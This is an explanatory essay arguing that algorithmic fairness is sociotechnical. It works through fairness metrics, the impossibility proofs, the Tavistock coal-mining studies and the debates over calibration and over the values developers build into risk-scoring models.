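# Why Algorithmic Fairness Is a Sociotechnical Phenomenon: Developers' Values, Affected People and Public Debate

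## How fairness is measured, and what a sociotechnical system is

Algorithmic fairness is the question of whether decisions made with an algorithm treat people and groups justly. The term also covers the methods for measuring and improving fairness. The question arises whenever an organisation uses a statistical model to help choose among people, for example when deciding which defendants to release before trial, which patients to offer extra care, or which welfare applications to investigate.

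Computer scientists have mostly treated fairness as a mathematical property that engineers can measure in a model and correct. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) disputed this view after reviewing 310 articles. They argued that an algorithmic system's outcomes depend on social and technical structures that influence each other, so adjusting the model is only part of making the system fair. Their argument combines statistical measures of fairness, most of which are simple fractions, with a separately developed theory of work organisation that began in British coal mines.

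### From a score to a decision

A risk model gives each person a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely some outcome is, such as the police arresting a defendant again or a welfare application containing a mistake. Researchers call the quantity that the model learns to predict its target variable. Someone has to set a threshold, and the system then acts on ("flags") everyone who scores above it. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city's model flagged every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

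A confusion matrix compares a system's decisions with what turned out to be true and sorts people into four cells. A true positive (TP) is someone the system correctly flagged, and a false positive (FP) is someone it wrongly flagged. A false negative (FN) is someone it should have flagged but didn't, and a true negative (TN) is someone it was right not to flag. "Positive" refers only to the outcome being predicted, which in criminal justice or fraud control is bad for the person.

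The common measures of fairness count these same cells and divide by different totals:

- Statistical parity holds when the system flags the same share of every group. That share is (TP + FP) divided by all members of the group.
- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share wrongly flagged among people for whom the outcome is not true.
- The false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), is the share wrongly flagged among the people flagged.
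- The false positive share is FP divided by all members of the group.

These fractions are useful to different people. Applicants who filled in the form correctly care about the false positive rate, because it is their chance of being investigated anyway. An investigator reviewing flagged files cares more about the false discovery rate. A city can use the false positive share to measure how heavily mistaken investigations fall on each community as a whole, which is why Amsterdam chose to equalise it.

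Calibration concerns the scores, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated when it corresponds to the same actual likelihood in every group. If 70% of the people scored 0.7 in one group turn out positive, then 70% of those scored 0.7 in the other group must too. To check this, an analyst sorts people by score and counts the positives (TP and FN together) at each score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, a decision-maker who sees two people with the same score has an incentive to treat them differently according to their group.

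### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model scores two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people score 0.3 and 50 score 0.7. In group B, 80 score 0.3 and 20 score 0.7. The scores are accurate in both groups, so 30% of the low scorers and 70% of the high scorers turn out positive. These rates and the score counts determine each group's base rate, the share of its members who turn out positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags all the high scorers and nobody else.

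| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positives | 35 | 14 |
| False positives | 15 | 6 |
| False negatives | 15 | 24 |
| True negatives | 35 | 56 |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 9.7% |
| False positive share | 15% | 6% |
| False negative rate, FN / (TP + FN) | 30% | 63% |

The investigator sees no problem, because three in ten flags are wrong in both groups. But among people without the outcome, those in A are about three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in B. Nobody has tampered with the scores, and the threshold is the same for everyone.

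Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how such a gap affects penalties when a flag brings a harsher sentence. Under the simplest policy, people below the threshold get a minimum penalty and people above it get a maximum. Among those who would not have reoffended, the average penalties in the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a flag adds ten months, people in A who would not have reoffended serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in B. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case an extra flag may be a benefit. Which group has reason to complain therefore depends on what the organisation does with the flag, which the table does not show.

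### What the proofs rule out

Moving the threshold does not get rid of the conflict. Chouldechova showed why with an equation that ties the measures together. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting true and false positives. A group of N people has p × N × (1 − FNR) true positives and (1 − p) × N × FPR false positives. The ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two counts into that ratio and solving for FPR gives the equation. For group B, FPR is 0.38/0.62 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.368, or 9.7%, as in the table.

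If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different base rates, the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them while the factor with PPV does not. The groups therefore cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. Base rates do differ in practice. Chouldechova used records from Broward County, Florida, on defendants scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool whose fairness was then in public dispute. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, much as in the example.

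The result rules out less than people sometimes suppose. Even where true rates differ, a system can reduce bias in the false positive rate without increasing it in the false discovery rate or in statistical parity. If the system in the example flagged only 16 of the 50 high scorers in A, chosen at random, the false discovery rate in A would on average stay at 30%, and the false positive rate would fall to 9.6%, level with B. The shares flagged would also move closer together, to 16% in A and 20% in B. Lighthouse Reports was therefore wrong to write that such a reduction will "invariably" increase bias in one or both of the other measures. However, the system would now miss 78% of the people in A for whom the outcome is true, against 63% in B. An authority could accept that if it did not much mind missing cases.

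Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. Its first condition is strict calibration, meaning that 70% of people who score 0.7 have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome do too. In the example, the scores are calibrated but the averages differ. People with the outcome average 0.58 in A and 0.45 in B, and people without it average 0.42 in A and 0.34 in B.

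Their proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. Write x for the average score of people for whom the outcome is not true and y for the average score of the rest. In a group with base rate p, this gives:

(1 − p)x + py = p

If two groups have different base rates, x and y can be the same in both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. So calibration and the two equal averages can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model never errs. Requiring only near-equality helps little, because data that come close to meeting all the conditions must also come close to one of those two cases. The proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to a computer.

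Kleinberg and colleagues note that giving up calibration makes it possible to equalise both error rates, but they expressly declined to recommend which demand should yield. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to a software package for measuring fairness, concludes that the conflict has no mathematical solution because it rests on different understandings of fairness. That seems right, though the proofs leave out more than the choice of measure. They start from a finished table in which somebody has already defined the groups, chosen the outcome and recorded who had that outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, describe recidivism as future arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the person arrested.

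### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The idea that people and equipment jointly produce a result has roots in a study of the British coal industry that the Tavistock Institute, a research body in London, began in 1949. Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, traces the approach to a group of therapists and researchers who had helped war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life and wanted to apply their techniques to industrial work. The government had just nationalised the mines. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20%.

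Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Mechanisation had brought in "longwall" mining, in which a large group of men worked a long coal face, each doing a single task under close supervision. But in one seam, the Haighmoor, Bamforth found small groups of miners who swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves, much as miners had done before mechanisation. Output was high and absence low. Trist and Bamforth published the founding paper in 1951, but it dealt with conventional longwall work. The regional coal board did not want them to mention the Haighmoor, for fear of raising expectations it could not meet.

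Trist proposed treating a workplace as a socio-technical system made up of people and equipment, in which economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the people and equipment fit each other. By contrast, engineers of the time assumed that a technology determines the organisation around it.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe the best-known evidence, a comparison of two coal faces in the same seam. Both faces used the same cutting technology and had the same set of jobs. On one, the men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men split a single pay packet equally and rotated among tasks and shifts. The separate groups had little reason to avoid causing problems for the next shift, and jobs that one group created for another took up a quarter of the time at the face. The separate groups produced 78%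 of the face's estimated potential and missed 20% of shifts, while the 41-man team produced 95% and missed 8.2%.

The comparison covers only one pair of faces, and the estimates of potential include adjustments for differences in the coal and the haulage. Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. The faces differed in both pay and job rotation, so nobody can tell from these figures which mattered more. Even so, an inspector who examined only the cutting machines could not have explained why one face did so much better than the other.

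Scholars of information systems, the field that studies computers in organisations, later adopted the idea. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, stresses its role in the introduction of computer systems. Sarker, Chatterjee and Xiao (2013), in *How "Sociotechnical" Is Our IS Research*, set out the usual version, in which a system has a technical subsystem of hardware, software, databases and techniques, and a social subsystem of employees with their knowledge, skills and relationships. In this approach, designers should seek a fit between the two that serves both productivity and humane aims such as enjoyment of work. Sarker and colleagues also report the objection that the approach neglects power.

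That objection matters more for fairness. The miners were part of the system and could bargain over it, but a defendant or a welfare applicant is outside the organisation that scores them and may never learn the score. The debate about algorithms therefore needs a broader definition of "sociotechnical system" than the coal studies needed. Under this definition, the system consists of people, organisations, rules, data and machines that shape one another, so nobody can work out the result by looking at only one part.

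### One word in several disciplines

People who agree that an algorithm should be fair may mean different things by "fair". *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) traces the word through the disciplines that now work on such systems. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without a sufficient business need. Lawyers also count due process as part of fairness, including the chance to see the evidence, correct it and be heard. Metrics calculated from a confusion matrix don't measure whether people had that chance.

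Philosophers ask what makes a treatment fair. John Rawls asked what society people would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. Utilitarians add up the good and the harm, an approach that Mulligan and colleagues also find in many technical measures. Social scientists look at institutions and power. Those who see race as a product of social practice object to treating it as a variable that an analyst can remove or hold constant. Mathematicians and computer scientists usually define fairness for a specific task, such as dividing a cake so that nobody envies another's slice, or matching error rates across groups.

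A system can satisfy a measure of this last kind in absurd ways. Mulligan and colleagues imagine a model that accepts 80% of men by its ordinary rule and 80% of women at random. It meets statistical parity, but few people would call it fair. They conclude that the statistical criteria work better as descriptions of particular kinds of unfairness that a reasonable system should avoid than as definitions of fairness. They also attribute part of the bitterness over COMPAS to confusion on this point, because it was unclear how the people arguing about the tool were assessing fairness.

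## The argument that fairness is a sociotechnical matter

Dolata and colleagues base their argument on three premises, one of which is that making an algorithm is a social practice. Developers pursue epistemic values, which are standards for good knowledge such as accuracy, consistency and generality. They also bring contextual values, which are moral, political, personal or commercial concerns. Different definitions of fairness suit different people's interests, so a developer's background may lead them to favour one measure over another.

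Another premise is that an algorithm's effect on people depends on where and for what purpose organisations use it. Dolata and colleagues mention a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for care and disadvantaged thousands of people from racial minorities. The remaining premise is that the public now debates algorithms. COMPAS, for example, improved after pressure from campaign groups.

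The article states these premises in one paragraph and supports them with citations rather than new data. Most of the work went into the preceding literature review.

### What researchers take for granted

Most of the 310 articles came from four computer science conferences (166) or from a search of leading journals in many fields (114). Dolata and colleagues sorted them by whether they treated fairness as a technical or a social matter, then looked for what each side assumed without arguing for it. Researchers use this method, called problematisation, to question a field's assumptions instead of finding gaps in its results.

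| Assumption | Found in | What it takes for granted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Technical work | Every problem has a technical solution | A paper proposes four new fairness metrics and counts a better score on them as success |
| Equivalence | Technical work | Ideals of fairness are interchangeable | A paper seeks one framework that can handle any definition |
| Translation | Technical work | Legal and moral rules go into mathematics without loss | A legal test that lets a decision-maker justify a disparity becomes a demand for near-equal representation |
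| Distributiveness | Technical work | Every fairness problem is about who gets how much | Face recognition that fails for some people of colour is an affront to their dignity, but researchers report it as an error rate |
| Explicitness | Technical work | Developers can list the relevant prejudices in advance | A model allows for a well-known prejudice against foreigners but misses a local one |
| Independence | Technical work | A solution still works in other settings, at other times and alongside other components | Researchers test a method on census data from the 1990s and recommend it for future use |
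| Black box | Social work | Technical methods are all much alike | Critics overlook that some methods need data on race and others alter the data |
| Bad actor | Social work | Either the technology or the people are to blame | One author blames big data and another blames developers, but neither identifies the faulty component |
| Purity | Social work | Either the courts or the algorithms are free of bias | Legal scholars compare risk scores with an idealised judge |

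Dolata and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with quotations, which cannot show how common each assumption is. They acknowledge that papers differ in which assumptions they make, and they name several exceptions. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, accept the three premises but concede that the listed assumptions may be somewhat stereotypical. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular study.

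The independence assumption can fail for purely arithmetic reasons. Suppose an employer uses two filters in a row, and each satisfies statistical parity because it would pass 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. If the same 50 people in A pass both filters, but only 25 people in B do, the employer interviews twice as many people from A. This can happen without human intervention, so the example is a reason not to test components separately, but it isn't evidence that fairness depends on society.

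### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had already traced similar mistakes to abstraction, the programmer's practice of describing a component only by its inputs and outputs. It identified five "traps".

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that is meant to be fair. A risk tool for pretrial hearings might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if the court uses the recommended thresholds. But judges follow such recommendations only some of the time. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20% of each group, and judges overrule half of those recommendations for the first group and a quarter for the second. The court then detains 10% of the first group and 15% of the second, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both.

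The portability trap comes from reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit. To a programmer, predicting loan defaults and predicting crimes can look like the same task. Selbst and colleagues compare this to a case studied by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which French engineers designed light bulbs and generators for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

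The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. In American law, firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so no measure calculated from outcomes can distinguish the two cases. A formula also can't establish which errors matter most. Selbst and colleagues suggest that an employer screening résumés might tolerate false positives, since an interview will follow, whereas a court should worry about them because they keep people in jail.

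A new tool can also change the behaviour and aims of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges have at least seven reasons for punishing, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score measures only how likely someone is to reoffend, so it may lead judges to give more weight to locking up dangerous people and less to the other reasons. Finally, the solutionism trap is to overlook that the best response may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build the model at all.

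### Have the two literatures come closer?

Recent work suggests that engineers now acknowledge the problem more than they change their methods. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in the distribution of results. Of the 25 human-science studies, 23 defined it as a product of history and politics, shaped by power and inequality.

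Engineering research shows some signs of moving towards a sociotechnical view of fairness. The difficulty that engineering reviews raised most often was that fairness depends on context, and 19 of the 45 defined fairness partly by how an organisation reaches its decisions. But 39 discussed changing the model to promote fairness, while 13 discussed involving people in the process and four discussed making fairness part of the design process. Seven of the human-science studies argued for refusing to build some systems at all, an option missing from the list of approaches that Valença and de Souza Santos drew from the engineering reviews.

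The comparison probably exaggerates the distance between engineering and the human sciences. Valença and de Souza Santos searched specifically for human-science studies that examine the social effects of algorithms or criticise engineers' approaches, so some contrast was inevitable. In addition, the engineering sources are reviews, which lag behind the research they cover.

Bargh and colleagues, who work mostly at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, try to give both sides a common model. It divides the work into defining fairness, designing the system and operating it, with a technical and a social part at each stage. The model combines the two sides' vocabularies, but it is a conceptual proposal, and they do not test whether mixed teams produce fairer systems.

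### Is fairness a property of algorithms at all?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, goes further than Dolata and colleagues. A category error means ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour a number is. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that the question "Is this algorithm fair?" can be about the algorithm's statistical properties, in which case the answer has little bearing on harm or justice, or about the whole decision-making process, in which case nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm. Selbst and colleagues made much the same point in 2019, writing that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice.

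Narayanan asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge. Hiring software raises a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably. A tool like this could treat every group equally and still demean applicants who have to perform for it. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid jobs, and a fairness measure applied to one system at a time will not detect that pattern.

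These examples show that equal error rates are not enough for justice, but not that calling an algorithm unfair is meaningless. Narayanan does not consistently treat it as meaningless either. He accepts that fairness metrics can help diagnose problems, and says that in a small number of cases a discriminatory algorithm adequately explains the problem. The more defensible version of his claim is that an algorithm's statistics often reveal little about how an institution treats people.

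### Three claims under one name

The claim that fairness is sociotechnical can mean that social factors help determine how fairly people are treated, that social agreement settles what counts as fair, or that technical changes alone cannot make a system fair. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, someone who believes that fairness has one correct meaning everywhere would reject the second claim but could still accept that judges' habits affect whether a court is fair.

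The premises support the causal claim best. If developers' values influence which measure they choose, and that measure influences whom the system flags, those values are among the causes of the result. The organisation's use of the flag is another cause, because the same flag can lead to help or to a longer sentence. Public debate is a cause only where it changes something, as it reportedly did with COMPAS.

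None of the premises establishes the definitional claim. A developer's values may explain why a company adopted a measure without making that measure right. Public disagreement does not establish the claim either, since some of the people who disagree can be wrong. Dolata and colleagues lean towards the definitional claim when they call fairness an inherently social concept that people constantly form and dispute. But they also cite research that finds a sense of fairness in other primates, which suggests that fairness does not depend entirely on human agreement. Another problem is that if agreement decided what was fair, the first people to criticise a widely accepted practice would be wrong by definition.

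Narayanan, and Selbst and colleagues, offer a better argument for a similar claim. In 2016, reporters looked at which areas got free same-day delivery from Amazon, and found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to have access to it. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that democratic politics, in the broad sense of public life, should decide how far a company must correct for a country's past injustice. Selbst and colleagues similarly argue that writing one definition of fairness into code without an open process takes sides in a political dispute. Both arguments concern who has the authority to choose a definition, and a parliament may be the right body to choose one but still choose badly.

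The premises support a weaker version of the repair claim. If a model's effects depend on how people use it, a fairer model does not guarantee fairer treatment. Dolata and colleagues conclude only that nobody can predict an improvement in the whole system from an improvement in its technical part. Technical repairs may still work, and Narayanan gives examples that succeeded to varying degrees, such as Facebook's changes to how it delivers advertisements and a British police force's changes to a risk tool that might have flagged too many people from poorer areas. He adds that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure, which is evidence for the causal claim.

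Having an employee sign off each decision does not guarantee fairness, though organisations often assume that the employee will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Dolata and colleagues cite evidence that employees tend to rely on the algorithm's decisions and justify them instead of checking them. Adding a reviewer may therefore achieve little unless the organisation also changes the reviewer's time, information or incentives.

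### Is the argument trivially true?

A sceptic could accept the causal claim but find it uninformative, because every technology has makers, users and critics. Selbst and colleagues themselves write that technology always involves social actors. In their example, a mobile phone needs network operators, regulators and standards bodies as well as batteries and satellites. If fairness is sociotechnical only in the way that a phone call is, readers learn nothing specific about fairness from the argument.

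Selbst and colleagues answer with the example of a judge. Unlike a thermometer's reading, which is right or wrong whatever the doctor does next, a promise about racial disparity in detention can become false when the judge departs from a tool's recommendations, even if the tool works as designed. A guarantee about the tool may therefore not hold for the system that includes the judge. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as an institution or a likely human response, in the system they analyse, and tell users which parts the guarantee covers. They don't ask designers to include everything, which would be impossible.

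Narayanan describes research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who found that introducing risk scores into Kentucky's bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. An audit of the scores could not have found the cause of the gap.

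This seems a good reply to the objection that the claim is trivial, but it works only case by case. The general claim that fairness is sociotechnical is close to a truism until someone identifies a social factor and shows that it changed the outcome.

### Does calibration hold in any social setting?

A more serious objection comes from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), in which the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most statistical measures are not requirements of fairness, but that calibration may be. If calibration is a requirement, it applies to an algorithm's predictions in every society, whatever people there agree on. This would count against the definitional claim and a literal reading of Narayanan's claim of a category error.

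Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each carries a label with its chance. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other algorithm could expect to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. In his example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

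| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

The rooms have the same base rate but differ on every other measure. Of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden examines, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. It makes fewer mistakes in room A because the coins' chances of landing heads are further from 0.5 there. The violations therefore do not depend on unequal base rates, unlike the conflicts that Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm can violate the other ten criteria, although a violation may still be a reason to suspect unfairness.

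Hedden's brief positive argument for calibration is that, without it, the same score would be evidence of a different probability in each group, and using the score would seem to treat people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is sufficient, since an algorithm might also need to ignore group membership. He acknowledges that this second requirement can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are those based on the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm use group membership. Many people would find that much harder to accept if the groups were defined by race instead of by room.

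In a published reply to Hedden, researchers argue that people are not coins. In a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute website, they accept that the criteria he rejects are not necessary for every system, but argue that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. The criteria might even be necessary for some common systems. Hedden had already said that his example was unrealistic, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a universal requirement. Both positions can be true, in which case the setting determines which criteria matter.

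Other replies question whether fairness requires calibration. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that it may in one case and not in another, so conclusions from single examples do not generalise. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

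The most detailed criticism is by Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Her example concerns people who all received a score of 8, which is meant to indicate an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows how many in each group actually had it, with equal numbers of people in each group:

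| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has an 80% chance of the outcome if an analyst considers her race or her age, 67.5% if the analyst considers her sex, and 70% if the analyst considers all three. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no generally accepted solution. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. For any other predictor, an analyst could group together the people who scored 8 and had the outcome, and the rate in that group would be 100%. Hu thinks philosophers missed the problem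 because their examples gave people only one characteristic, such as the room they were in.

Hu's argument weakens the usual reason for valuing calibration more than it weakens Hedden's coin example. Defenders of calibration can make a narrower claim, which Hu anticipates, that calibration by race prevents unfairness connected with race but does not guarantee anything about an individual's true probability. That protection would still be worthwhile. But Hedden's criterion applies to each "relevant group", and the formula does not specify which groups are relevant. A country's history may give good reasons to check calibration by race before calibration by height. Those reasons are social, although they could be good even in a country where most people rejected them.

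## How a developer's choices carry values into an algorithm

Building an algorithm that scores people involves deciding whether to predict anything, what to predict, which data, model and fairness measure to use, and at what threshold to act. Most of these decisions have more than one technically sound answer. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that systems for predicting reoffending are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because building them requires trade-offs. Testing that claim means asking how far the evidence and the standards of good science settle each decision.

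### Epistemic and contextual values

In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) note that scholars of scientific modelling often separate epistemic values, which concern how well a model matches the world, from contextual values.

The best-known list of epistemic values comes from a 1977 essay by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. He named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (whether a theory leads to new findings). Kuhn thought these criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it", so two scientists can accept the whole list and still disagree. His example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, with the Sun there. Which system was simpler depended on what an astronomer wanted to simplify.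 Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to give a rough explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

Larry Laudan, another philosopher, called such standards "cognitive values". He later argued that several of them have little to do with truth. For example, scientists want theories with broad scope because they want to explain a lot, but a broader theory contains more claims about the world, so it can be wrong in more ways.

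The term "contextual values" comes from Helen Longino's book *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), which contrasted them with values that follow from the goals of science itself. Longino later came to doubt this distinction. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* describes how Longino compared Kuhn's list of values with a rival one drawn from feminist work on science, which includes novelty and a readiness to recognise many different kinds of things. Consistency, which is on Kuhn's list, requires a new theory to fit accepted ones. If the accepted theories have ignored women, insisting on consistency will tend to preserve the omission, so a researcher who wants to correct it has a reason to prefer novelty. Longino concluded that the choice between the lists depends partly on social and political aims.

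### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in such inferences inductive risk.

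Rudner was describing what accepting a hypothesis involves. He did not claim to know what scientists think when they accept one, and said that nobody could settle that "from the armchair". Similarly, his argument can show that a developer's choice requires a judgement about how bad the possible errors would be, but not that the developer noticed making that judgement.

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Counting borderline tissue as malignant could exaggerate the danger and lead to needless regulation, while counting it as benign could leave people exposed. Douglas argued that researchers should consider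 such consequences whenever they make an uncertain judgement, even if they are only preparing the data. Developers make many such judgements before a model produces any scores.

### Whether to predict, and what

A court that is worried about reoffending can use records to predict who will reoffend or to study what helps people stay out of prison. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) describes this choice of purpose as a core ethical issue in risk assessment, beyond bias and accuracy. Epistemic values are relevant to the choice because the records may be too poor for either purpose, but those values give no reason to prefer detaining people to helping them.

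Philosophers usually leave the decision to predict out of the debate, as Johnson does, because everyone agrees that values guide the choice of a research question. This makes sense in a dispute about scientific inference, but the decision to predict may matter more to a defendant than any later decision.

Once the developers have decided to predict, they need a target variable. They have epistemic reasons to pick one that officials record reliably and that a model can predict well. But accuracy is a fair basis for comparing models only if they share a target. If one model predicts rearrest correctly for 70% of people and another predicts violent offences correctly for 65%, that doesn't make the first better at identifying violent people. Someone has to decide which outcome matters, just as a hospital does when it chooses whether to predict illness or costs.

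The developer's choice of target also determines the base rates, and so can determine whether a system faces the conflict between fairness measures. In the worked example with groups A and B, the base rates were 50% and 38%. Suppose those figures count rearrests for any offence, and that 24% of each group is rearrested for a violent offence. If the developer predicts only violent rearrests, the base rate is 24% in both groups. The proofs that the measures conflict apply only when base rates differ, so they no longer rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates.

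### Data and features

Good data are plentiful, consistent and representative, but how representative they need to be depends on their use. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses a neural network from 1989 that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits. Their data came from postcodes on mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the network made some mistakes on styles of handwriting missing from the training set. The team could reasonably accept these mistakes because a misread envelope does little damage, but the same gap in the data would be much harder to excuse in a system that advises on bail.

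Like the pathologists with their slides, developers also have to decide how to label doubtful cases. They must decide, for example, whether an arrest counts if prosecutors drop the charge, or whether a welfare applicant has made a mistake if the form was confusing. Consistency requires applying one rule to everybody, but many rules would meet that requirement.

Features are the pieces of information about a person that a model uses. Developers have reason to include any feature that makes predictions more accurate, but some useful features are hard to justify. For example, a model might score defendants 0.3 or 0.7 depending on whether a parent went to prison. Developers might decide that defendants should not suffer for a parent's imprisonment and drop the feature. If the model also ignores group membership and has no other information, it can only give everyone 0.44, because 88 of the 200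 people have the outcome, and this raises the score of everyone who had 0.3.

Both scores are accurate given the information they use. The more detailed score gives the court more information, which is an epistemic reason to keep the feature. There is also a practical reason to keep it, because without it, at a threshold of 0.5, the system flags nobody and misses all 88 people with the outcome. Whether dropping the feature is worth missing those people is a moral question that can't be settled with more data.

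### The model and its errors

Developers can choose a simple model, such as a points system, or a more flexible one. A flexible model can capture real differences between people, but it can also fit chance patterns, and testing it on new data helps to show which has happened. Testing does not show how much accuracy a court should give up for a model that defendants can understand, and Biddle includes this trade-off among the points where values enter.

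Johnson argues that even a preference for simplicity can carry social assumptions. In 1992, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. In Johnson's interpretation, the trial researchers kept things simple by treating men as the standard case.

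The example is less clear than Johnson suggests. The dose was wrong for many women, so concern for accuracy alone was enough reason to test the sexes separately. But the case does show that concern for accuracy helps only with differences that somebody thinks to look for.

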